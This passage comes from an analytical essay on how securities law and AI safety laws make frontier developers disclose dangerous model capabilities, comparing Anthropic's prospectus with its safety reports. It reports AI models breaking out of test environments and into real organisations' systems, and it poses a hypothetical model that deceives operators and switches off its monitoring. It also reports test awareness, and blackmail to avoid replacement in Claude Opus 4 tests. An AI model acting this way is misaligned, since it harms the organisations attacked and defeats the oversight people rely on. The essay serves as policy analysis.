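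The developer would have a weaker argument that the item doesn't apply if the model had first escaped from a test environment, because the escape might count as a compromise of the developer's own systems. The item would also apply more clearly if the developer stored its data with the victim, since the definition includes systems that a company uses but doesn't own. Either way, the incident would have to be material to the developer's shareholders. The SEC wrote the item for companies that suffer attacks, so a listed victim would have a clearer duty to report than a listed developer whose model carried out the attack.

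Even if a developer avoided reporting the attack under Item 1.05, the Alphabet ruling would make it risky to tell investors in its next quarterly report that nothing had changed. But that report might come three months after the attack, and the victim's customers would want to know within days.

Under Regulation FD, which the SEC adopted in 2000, if an executive deliberately tells an analyst or fund manager material news, the company must tell the public at the same time. If the disclosure was accidental, the company must tell the public promptly. The rule doesn't make a company disclose a fact it has told nobody. It also doesn't stop a developer from sharing test results with outside safety evaluators who have agreed to keep them confidential.

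A listing also increases the legal risk of documents that a developer already publishes. A false statement in a private developer's system card is unlikely to lead to a securities claim unless the company used it to sell shares. Once the shares trade publicly, investors may read the same system card before they buy, and can sue over a material statement that the company knew was false. That should discourage lies about safety. It may also lead lawyers to remove frank passages, since under *Macquarie* a company faces less legal risk if it says nothing.

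### What a company can say before an offering

Section 5(c) of the Securities Act generally bars a company from offering shares to anyone before it publicly files its registration statement, according to Securities Law Blog's *SEC Proposes Simplification Of Filer Status Categories*. Lawyers call a violation gun-jumping. Submitting a confidential draft doesn't lift the ban, so it still applies to OpenAI. The SEC interprets "offer" to include publicity that builds demand for the shares, even if it doesn't mention a price. Congress wanted people to base their decisions on a prospectus, which carries legal liability, and enthusiastic interviews could persuade them to buy before they had read one.

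Google risked breaking this rule in 2004, when *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company listed. Google added the interview to its prospectus, which exposed the company to liability for anything misleading in the interview. The company also warned that it might have to buy back shares if a court found that the interview had broken the law.

The SEC allows a company to issue a short notice that it plans an offering, including the expected timing, and since 2019 has allowed any company to sound out large institutional investors privately. Rule 163A also protects statements made more than 30 days before the public filing if they don't refer to the offering. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* 44 days before Anthropic's filing, but a company is also expected under the rule to take reasonable steps to limit further distribution during the last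 30 days.

Rule 169 lets an unlisted company keep releasing the factual business information that it regularly gives customers and suppliers. Anthropic released two models between its public filing and its roadshow. Ordinary technical information about them would probably qualify if it was intended for users and followed the company's usual practice. A sudden campaign telling investors that the models would transform the economy would be much harder to defend.

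These rules restrict attempts to sell shares, so they give a developer little excuse for hiding a danger from the public. But a warning about a powerful model can also advertise the company. If a developer announces that a model is too good at breaking into computers to release, investors may conclude that the company has built something valuable. A cautious lawyer might therefore shorten such a warning when the public has most reason to read it.

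In May 2026 the SEC proposed to relax these limits. Croke Fairchild's *SEC Proposed Reforms to Registered Offerings and Filer Status Framework* (2026) reports that the plan would widen Rules 163A, 168 and 169 to permit more ordinary business communication around an offering. *The SEC's Proposal on Registered Offering Reform*, by Juarez, Pinedo and Hirshberg, describes the wider package as potentially the most significant offering reform in over 20 years. The comment period closed on 27 July, and National Law Review's *Proposed Registered Offering Reform* said it was uncertain whether the SEC would adopt any of the package. If it does, companies could publish safety information with less fear of gun-jumping, but they could also promote themselves more freely.

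### What the SEC has changed and what it has proposed

The SEC has already changed its position on arbitration clauses, which SpaceX used to limit shareholder lawsuits. In September 2025 it announced that such a clause would no longer affect its decision on when a registration statement takes effect. The Supreme Court ruled in 1953 that investors couldn't sign away their right to go to court under the Securities Act, but it reversed itself in 1989. In a 2013 antitrust case, the Court also ruled that an arbitration agreement binds people even when pursuing a claim would cost more than they could recover. The SEC concluded that the securities laws don't override these agreements, but acknowledged that the clauses could deter some investors from suing.

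State law may limit how far the change spreads. Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, amended its corporate law in 2025 to require that shareholders be able to bring certain claims in at least one court in the state. Mondaq's *SEC Issues Policy Statement on Mandatory Arbitration Provisions* describes this as effectively ruling out mandatory arbitration, although the SEC left open whether federal law might override the state's. A developer that wanted a mandatory arbitration clause could incorporate in Texas, as SpaceX did, which would weaken the threat of Section 11 lawsuits.

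Paul Atkins, the SEC's chair, also wants to shorten what companies file. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), he complained that the regulation had grown from "the size of a gym locker" to that of an AI data center, and opened a review centred on materiality. A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026) describes his standard as information that is financially useful to investors' decisions. Regulation S-K has no item on dangerous AI capabilities, so whether companies must disclose them already depends on materiality. Given his focus on investors, Atkins is unlikely to add such an item for the benefit of people who don't own shares.

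Separately, the SEC proposed on 13 November to cut back what companies disclose about executive pay. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) notes that the existing requirements remain in force. Pay disclosure is somewhat relevant to safety because it can show whether executives earn bonuses for revenue or for meeting safety goals.

Under an SEC proposal from May, a newly listed company of any size would wait 60 months, instead of 12, before the full requirements could apply to it, according to Mondaq's *SEC’s Filer Status Proposal*. Until then, it could publish less about its finances and executive pay, and it wouldn't need an outside auditor to vouch for its internal financial controls. If the rule covered companies that have already listed, Anthropic could receive this lighter treatment until late 2031 while being worth about $1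 trillion.

Shareholders could also lose one way to request more disclosure. Rule 14a-8 lets a qualifying shareholder put a proposal, such as a request for a report on model testing, in the company's voting materials. In September 2026, the SEC proposed rescinding the rule, which is more than 80 years old, and leaving such proposals to state law and company charters.

The SEC proposed on 5 May to let companies report twice a year instead of four times, which is directly relevant to Altman's reasons for staying private. Under the SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), a company could replace its three quarterly reports with one semiannual report on a new Form 10-S, in addition to its annual report. The United States has required quarterly reports since 1970, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting* (2026).

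The rule was still a proposal in late November, and A&O Shearman expected final versions of several of the SEC's main proposals in early 2027. In *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (Knowledge at Wharton, 2026), accounting professors at the Wharton School argued that the SEC had overstated the rule's benefits and understated its harms.

If the SEC adopts the rule before OpenAI lists, OpenAI could go public with fewer mandatory reports in which a delayed model would show up as missing revenue. The relief might be small in practice. According to the Harvard forum's article, many companies that switch will probably keep releasing important financial figures every quarter, at least at first, partly because investors want them. These companies would still face quarterly questions about revenue, but they would have to update their risk factors only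 half as often. Anthropic released frontier models in September and November 2026, so a semiannual report could easily describe risks from models that customers had already stopped using.

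## What AI safety laws require of every large developer

If safety laws already make private developers disclose what their models can do, OpenAI hides less by staying private than its critics fear. California has had an AI safety law since the start of 2026, New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027, and the European Union has its own rules. The texts of these laws offer fairly good support for the claim that developers must disclose what models on sale can do, but poor support for the same claim about unreleased models.

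The three state laws share most of their wording. They define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX all qualify, whether or not they are publicly traded.

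A developer funded by investors and with no sales could build a frontier model and stay below the revenue threshold. It would have to report serious incidents and publish a few basic facts when it released the model, but it wouldn't have to publish its safety plan or risk assessments. It also wouldn't be subject to California's civil penalties. It would almost certainly be private, so securities law wouldn't require it to disclose much.

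| Law | In force | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Who receives the report | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
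| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audits from 2028 | 72 hours | The emergency management agency and the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU, AI Act | August 2025 for general-purpose models; fines from August 2026 | "Without undue delay" | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

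All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer must then tell the appropriate authority, such as the police.

### What California makes developers publish

DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) predicted that SB 53 would be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States. The law mainly addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

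A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage under SB 53. Suppose a model hacks into a hospital's computers and does $10 million of damage, and its developer loses $100 billion in market value as a result. Investors would have good reason to consider the hack material, but the damage would be far below the $1 billion that SB 53 treats as catastrophic.

*California SB 53* (2025, text in AGORA) requires a large developer to publish a safety framework on its website. The framework describes how the company decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The company must follow the framework or risk a penalty.

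The developer writes the framework and chooses its thresholds. It can also change them, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer could use this process to drop a promise to pause in some situation, and the law would require it only to explain why.

A large developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card with this information is enough. The developer can redact passages to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

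AI safety laws require large developers to disclose far more about a model's dangers than the SEC requires in a prospectus. The public should therefore learn roughly as much about the dangers of a model on sale from a private developer as from a listed one. A listing mainly adds financial information, such as how much revenue depends on the model.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. The ban covers statements to anyone, so it applies to an interview or blog post by a privately held company. Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalty.

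The penalties are tiny compared with a large developer's revenue. OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $1 million every 13 minutes. A developer that obeys SB 53 probably does so to avoid the publicity of a lawsuit, or because it would have published a system card anyway.

### What New York and Illinois add

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended law mostly follows California's, but developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it occurred, rather than 15 days. Under the amended text in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the new state office can also write further rules, including on what developers must share after an incident, so New York could require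 more than California without passing another law.

New York and Illinois require private developers to disclose more about their owners than listed ones. A private developer must tell the state who owns 5% or more of it, and who did during the previous five years, while a listed developer has to name only owners of 50% or more. As a private company, OpenAI would have to name at least the OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft. A listed company with no owner that large could file an empty list, but investors can usually find its large holders in SEC filings. The stricter rule for private companies therefore partly makes up for what they don't disclose publicly.

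Illinois goes furthest in checking what developers publish. From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year, which Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls a significant step beyond the other two states. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor can read unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the act, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and make no copies.

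The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, including its own framework, and examines its internal controls. The auditor doesn't have to decide whether a model is safe. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state also receives the redacted copy.

If OpenAI lists in 2027 as planned, its shares will go on sale before the first of these audits is due. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, because developers operate in all of them. That seems right for transparency reports, but only Illinois requires audits.

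### The European rules

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the EU's AI Act with the California and New York laws because all generally require developers to assess their risks and disclose how they manage them. The EU act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. These duties have no revenue test, so they can apply to a laboratory that has investors but no sales, if it offers its model in Europe.

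A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the computing threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents. Most of the detailed documentation goes to regulators, who have to protect trade secrets, so much of it may not reach the public.

A company with $50 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum fine for one violation.

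### A dangerous result before release

Suppose a developer's staff find on 1 March 2027 that an unreleased model can break into well-defended company networks on its own. The model hasn't attacked anyone, and the developer keeps using it internally to write software.

Neither a private nor a listed developer would have to file an incident report. The state laws define a "critical safety incident" as one of four things:

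- someone steals, alters or gains access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of the model, and death or injury results
- the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

A test that reveals an ability isn't on the list.

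California and New York would probably learn about it more slowly. Large developers must send each state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months, so the summary should arrive by about 1 June. A developer can choose a different reasonable schedule for California, but it needs New York's agreement to do the same there. A developer might also argue that it had no summary to send because its staff had only measured a model's ability and hadn't assessed the risk of internal use.

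If the developer plans to offer the model in Europe, the European Commission should already know that it exists, but the two-week notice covers computing power, not break-ins. The developer might tell the federal government nothing, because the pre-release review of models that President Trump set up in June 2026 is voluntary, as PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reported.

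The developer wouldn't have to tell the public anything yet. The states keep the internal-use summaries out of public records, and the transparency report isn't due until the developer deploys the model. Letting a few banks use the model would count as deployment, but giving outside testers access to evaluate it wouldn't. If the developer released the model on 1 September, it would have to publish the report by that day. It would never have to publish one for a model it only used internally.

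Listing makes a difference only for investors. A private developer could usually say nothing to them about the test result. A listed developer wouldn't have to announce it at once either, but it would have to update the risk factors in its first-quarter report, due around mid-May, if the result had materially changed them. Investors might then read a general sentence about models with stronger hacking abilities more than three months before the September release, but the report probably wouldn't include the test result itself.

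Suppose that on 10 March the same model, during ordinary work, deceives its operators and switches off the software monitoring it. If this showed a materially greater catastrophic risk, both developers would have to tell New York and Illinois by about 13 March and California by 25 March. The public might see the event only as part of an anonymous total in the states' annual reports, and the first report to cover it would probably appear in January 2028.

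If the model had done this in a test designed to provoke deception, it wouldn't count as an incident. That exception is sensible because developers should be free to look for bad behaviour, but it leaves awkward cases. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test environment and probably did far less than $1 billion of damage, so OpenAI could have argued that it met none of the four definitions.

The public learns less under these laws when more of the danger from a developer comes from models it uses internally. These include models that help build the next model, which Altman and Amodei expect to matter a great deal.

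### What employees can report

Employees may know about a test result months before any regulator does. In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate agreements OpenAI had its staff sign. According to the *Washington Post*, they alleged that the agreements made employees give up federal whistleblower awards and get the company's consent before giving confidential information to the authorities. An SEC rule, which also covers private companies, bars anyone from impeding people from reporting possible securities violations to the agency. OpenAI replied that its policy protected such disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit paperwork.

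Two months earlier, Altman had apologised for exit terms that could have cancelled former employees' vested equity. That threat is most effective at a private company, where staff can seldom sell their shares without the company's help. After a listing, people who have sold their shares have less to lose by speaking out.

The SEC's rule protects reports of securities violations, so in 2024 an employee who feared that a model could help someone make a weapon would have had to explain how the company was deceiving investors about it to be protected. SB 53 removed that requirement for some staff. Developers can't punish or silence employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe what they report, and must report it to the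 attorney general, a federal authority, a supervisor or a colleague with power to investigate, rather than to a journalist.

If the employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Other employees rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports that a company has broken the law but is poorly suited to reports about a model that is dangerous but legal.

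Large developers must also let these safety employees report anonymously inside the company. They must send monthly updates to the employee who made a report, and share the report with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any the report accuses. This internal channel could matter more than the route to the attorney general, because a director who had received such a report would find it hard to tell a court, after a listing, that she had investigated the prospectus and found nothing wrong.

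Most of these whistleblower protections will also apply in Illinois from January 2027. New York dropped both whistleblower protections and third-party audits from the final version of its law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Going public adds a federal protection that employees of private companies generally lack. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars listed companies from retaliating against employees who report suspected securities fraud, even if they only tell a supervisor.

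### Federal bills and the future of the state laws

In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect people who report AI security problems or violations to federal officials or within their company. The bill will lapse if the current Congress doesn't pass it before its term ends in early January 2027.

A broader House bill, the FRONTIER Act, could affect everything in the state laws except the whistleblower rules. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026 for developers above the same 10²⁶ threshold. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the bill as introduced would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan released an outline,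 but not the full text, of a revised version that would leave more protective state laws in force.

The outline does not specify who would decide whether a state law is more protective. Illinois's audit requirement looks easy to judge, but it would be harder to compare a federal five-day deadline for every incident with a state three-day deadline for only the worst ones.

At a panel on 1 December, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected to a provision that would block state laws for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Matt Schruers, who runs a technology trade group, wanted one national standard because conflicting state rules could drive smaller companies out of some states. This concern applies less to frontier laws, which share most of their text and exempt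 smaller companies from the most expensive duties.

Trump has tried to restrain the states without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and the Federal Trade Commission later sought comment on a statement that federal rules override some of them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that neither the order nor the statement is a statute. In January the Democrats will have majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes them as still lacking a clear plan for AI. Their majorities are too small to override a veto, so Trump would probably have to accept any federal law.

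### What the White House accord adds

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it isn't legally enforceable.

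Each company promised four layers of control. It will monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use, and keep them from hacking into systems. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator will check this too. An independent board committee will receive both sets of findings and make sure the problems are fixed. The companies committed to this whether or not it becomes law, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*.

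The accord could help most with an unreleased model that can break into networks. The accord's controls apply during training, so an auditor and several directors might learn of the result well before the public. The Illinois audits won't start until 2028, and they test compliance with the law more than whether the monitoring detects problems.

But the accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so one company could hire a demanding evaluator and another a lenient one. The four layers include reporting the findings to the board but not to the public. At SpaceX, an independent committee would belong to a board whose majority Musk can choose.

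A signatory would not break the law just by never hiring an auditor. But if it told customers that an auditor had approved its safeguards, it could violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements, whether the company was private or listed. If a listed company told investors the same thing, its shareholders could also sue, and they would have far more than $1 million at stake.

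## What the prospectuses say about dangerous capabilities

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026, after a summer of describing the same models in system cards, incident reports and a 186-page risk report. A rough comparison suggests that, on most matters, investors learned little about the models' dangers from the listing, because Anthropic had given more detail in its safety reports. The main exception was AI's role in AI research, where Anthropic made a stronger claim to investors in November than it had made to its users the day before.

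The table compares what Anthropic told investors, from a draft that leaked in September to the November amendments, with what it published elsewhere.

| Matter | What Anthropic told investors | Fact or possibility | What it reported elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber capability | People could use its models for attacks; a state-sponsored group did so in 2025, against about 30 targets | A general possibility and one dated fact | AI did 80 to 90% of that group's work |
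| Biological weapons | People could use AI to design them, and safeguards could fail | Possibility | 133 million contractor conversations ran without the relevant filters |
| Models noticing tests | Possible awareness of tests significantly limits what the company can learn from them | Awareness as possibility, the limit as fact | One 2025 model remarked on being tested in about 13% of one set of transcripts |
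| AI doing AI research | The company has met its threshold for dramatic acceleration | Fact since 10 November, based on a forecast | Its newest model doesn't meet the threshold, though this is uncertain |
| Break-ins during evaluations | Recent incidents show how autonomy can go wrong | Fact, beside a general warning | Four incidents, one of which went unnoticed from January to August |
| Safety spending | Safety is costly and its returns are unclear | Fact, without an amount in the leaked draft | About 6% of research computing in one week in July |

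### Counting the pages

Journalists mostly measured the warnings by page count. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) counted roughly 80 pages of risk factors in the 261-page main body of the leaked draft, compared with 48 pages on the business. It put SpaceX's risk factors at about 38 of 277 pages. For Anthropic's public filing in October, Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reported 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, while International Business Times counted 94.

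Risk factors took up about 31% of Anthropic's leaked draft, 28% of its public filing and 14% of SpaceX's prospectus. Anthropic's section grew by about 13 pages in a month while the section's share of the document shrank, though the two page counts may differ in whether they include front and back matter.

These figures are weak evidence of candour. Anthropic's pages also cover its reliance on Taiwanese chip factories, the theft of its data, the loss of key staff and local opposition to data centres. SpaceX had to cover risks from its rockets and satellites as well as AI. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies planning to go public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. They have little reason to leave one out, since an omission can lead to a lawsuit and an extra warning does them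 little harm.

Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to Wang and Soni, few companies, if any, had ever warned investors that their technology might cause human extinction.

### Break-ins that Anthropic found late

When Anthropic sent its first draft to the SEC on 1 June, it apparently didn't know that a Claude model had at least twice reached the internet without permission during a security test.

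After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face on 21 July, Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity evaluations for similar incidents. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found six affected, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The six runs made up three incidents, which Anthropic disclosed on 30 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in each incident a Claude model reached the internet and then gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems.

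Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that the models involved included Mythos 5 and an internal research model. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that the evaluations dated back to April and that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

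Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and added a fourth incident on 9 September. The incident happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*. The same partner had built all four evaluations, and the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds before release.

The partner's mistake can't explain every such incident. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the model had internet access by design, so a better barrier around the test wouldn't have prevented those actions.

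In its prospectus, Anthropic cited the recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of how an autonomous AI can produce unintended results, according to Hindustan Times. Anthropic also warned in general terms that models could gain access to other people's systems. The general warning alone would have been legally risky, since courts in California have let investors sue over risk factors that presented past events as mere possibilities. Lowenstein Sandler had already told its clients that the July disclosures showed the risk was "no longer hypothetical".

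An investor could therefore learn from the prospectus that break-ins had happened, but the incident reports better explain how. They also describe the delay in detection, which probably matters most to a shareholder. Six bad runs in 141,006 is a low rate, but one incident went unnoticed for about seven months, and Anthropic started looking only after a competitor's models had attacked another company. This is evidence of how well Anthropic monitors its models in general, including the ones it sells.

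The confidential drafts, which are now public, should show when Anthropic first told the SEC about the incidents.

### Two changes in 15 days on AI research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, is the company's framework for managing the risks of more capable models. A developer would meet one of its thresholds if AI sped up AI research enough to double the usual pace of capability improvements, so that advances that used to take two years took one.

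Anthropic strengthened its disclosures to investors about dangerous capabilities twice between 26 October and 10 November. In the first public filing, it wrote that progress might move "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", Boston 25 News reported. It also warned that a model helping to build its successor could pass on flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News. Both passages described possible future events.

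In the amendment of 2 November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article with a bot as co-author). According to IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese news report that translates the new passage, Anthropic also told investors that it had failed in the past to notice large accelerations in its research when they happened, and that it might fail again. The company added that no existing model had crossed the threshold, and that it was considering a change to its policy to keep humans in control of building frontier models.

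On 9 November, in the system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic told users that it didn't think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it told investors that the company had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

Zinner points out that these statements can both be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the company expects its research to go. But someone who read only the system card would probably have thought Anthropic was still below the threshold. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* interprets the determination as a reassessment of risk that does not necessarily reflect a recent discovery. The Romanian site also notes that Anthropic must now consider more monitoring, stronger security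 and more intensive testing.

METR, an outside nonprofit that assesses AI models, came close to the same figure. It published findings in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. This is just short of a doubling, which fits Anthropic's explanation that it relied on what it expected from future models.

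Any forecast in a prospectus carries some legal risk, but leaving this one out might have been riskier. If the price had fallen after Anthropic announced the decision in December, investors could have claimed that the company had hidden it from them when they bought shares.

Outsiders don't yet know whether SEC staff asked for either change, because the agency won't release its letters to Anthropic before mid-December. For now they can only compare versions and guess. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* compares the financial disclosures and reports that a table of contractual obligations was blank in the June draft, five confidential amendments and the October filing, until Anthropic filled it in on 2 November. The article cautions that companies also revise drafts for reasons other than SEC comments. Anthropic probably revised the passage on AI research for such a reason, since it based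 the passage on internal measurements and its expectations for unreleased models.

### Tests that a model can recognise

A safety test is good evidence only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Wang and Soni reported that Anthropic told investors its models might be aware of its evaluations, and that this created "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Anthropic also wrote that models sometimes develop unexpected abilities in training, which may be discovered only after release, when they have already caused serious incidents. Both warnings give investors reason to put less weight on any statement that a model passed its tests.

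Anthropic has given a number for this elsewhere, in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025). The model remarked on being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from one set of automated tests. This counts only the transcripts in which the model stated its suspicion, so the true share may be higher. A figure like this for each new model would be much more useful to investors than the word "significant".

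In the leaked draft, Anthropic also warned of "self-preserving behaviors", including attempts to "resist shutdown" and behaviour "resembling blackmail". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors* pointed out that the company listed these as possibilities, although cases had already been reported.

The best-known case comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025). Testers had the model act as an assistant at an invented company, where it read emails revealing that the company planned to replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. In one version of the test, the model tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs.

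The figure sounds worse than it is, because the testers deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid being replaced. It also concerns a model from 2025, so Anthropic had a reasonable case for leaving it out of the prospectus. The company may have answered part of the objection in the public filing. International Business Times, relying on other reports, wrote that Anthropic said in the filing that some models had shown self-preserving behaviour.

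Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* adds that Anthropic's research had found increasingly autonomous models sabotaging code, assisting fraud and manipulating information in controlled tests. If models can recognise such tests, the results could understate the danger, or overstate it if a model that suspects a scenario is invented plays the role it thinks the testers want.

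### Misuse and failed safeguards

Anthropic was more concrete about cyberattacks. It told investors that in September 2025 it had detected a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulating Claude Code, its programming tool, to try to break into about 30 targets worldwide. The group succeeded in a few cases, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

When Anthropic first reported the campaign in November 2025, it estimated that AI had done 80 to 90% of the work. That estimate is better evidence of the model's capabilities than the number of targets is, because a well-staffed group could attack 30 organisations with little help from AI.

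The warnings about biological weapons were more general. Anthropic wrote that people could use AI to design them and that it had guardrails to prevent this. NDTV Profit reported that Anthropic also warned its safeguards might fail if somebody bypassed them, if they became outdated or if staff accidentally disabled them.

Anthropic had given a much more specific example in its August risk report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, 133 million conversations with contractors had run without the filters that block help with biological weapons. If Anthropic left the filters off by accident, it later warned investors that such an accident could happen when one already had, on a very large scale. The danger was probably smaller than the number suggests, since people working for Anthropic are presumably less likely than the general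 public to want such a weapon.

In the same report, Anthropic also rated its risks, so readers can compare the ratings over time. In February it had rated the chance that its models would tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions "very low". In August it raised the rating to "low" because of the cybersecurity incidents, SiliconANGLE reported. Anthropic thought its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating but raised it to reflect uncertainty, according to The Next Web.

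The change was small, and nobody outside the company can say exactly what "low" means. But a regular reader would at least notice that Anthropic had become less confident. Most prospectus warnings, by contrast, use "could" or "may" and stay the same whether the risk has doubled or halved.

### What safety costs

Anthropic told investors in the leaked draft that its safety work was "resource-intensive", with unclear returns. It said it had to divide limited funds between computing power, expensive staff and safety. It also predicted that the market would reward reliable and trustworthy AI. It did not say how much it spent.

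The only recent figure for safety work came from outside the draft. In September, Anthropic announced that safety work had used about 6% of the computing power it devoted to AI research in one sample week in July. The figure leaves out salaries, and the total it is based on excludes the computing used to answer customers' questions. An investor can't convert it to dollars or use it to tell whether safety spending is keeping up with the company's growth.

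This seems the easiest gap to close. Unlike a method for getting around a safeguard, an annual figure for safety spending wouldn't help an attacker. Anthropic would have to decide what counts as safety work, and it could inflate the total by including routine quality checks. Investors could still compare one year with the next if the definition stayed the same.

The missing figure matters more because Anthropic told investors that new models drive its revenue. It described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier. If releases continue at that rate and the safety budget doesn't grow, each model gets less testing. Outsiders couldn't currently see this in the accounts.

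### Whether the warnings are candid, routine or promotional

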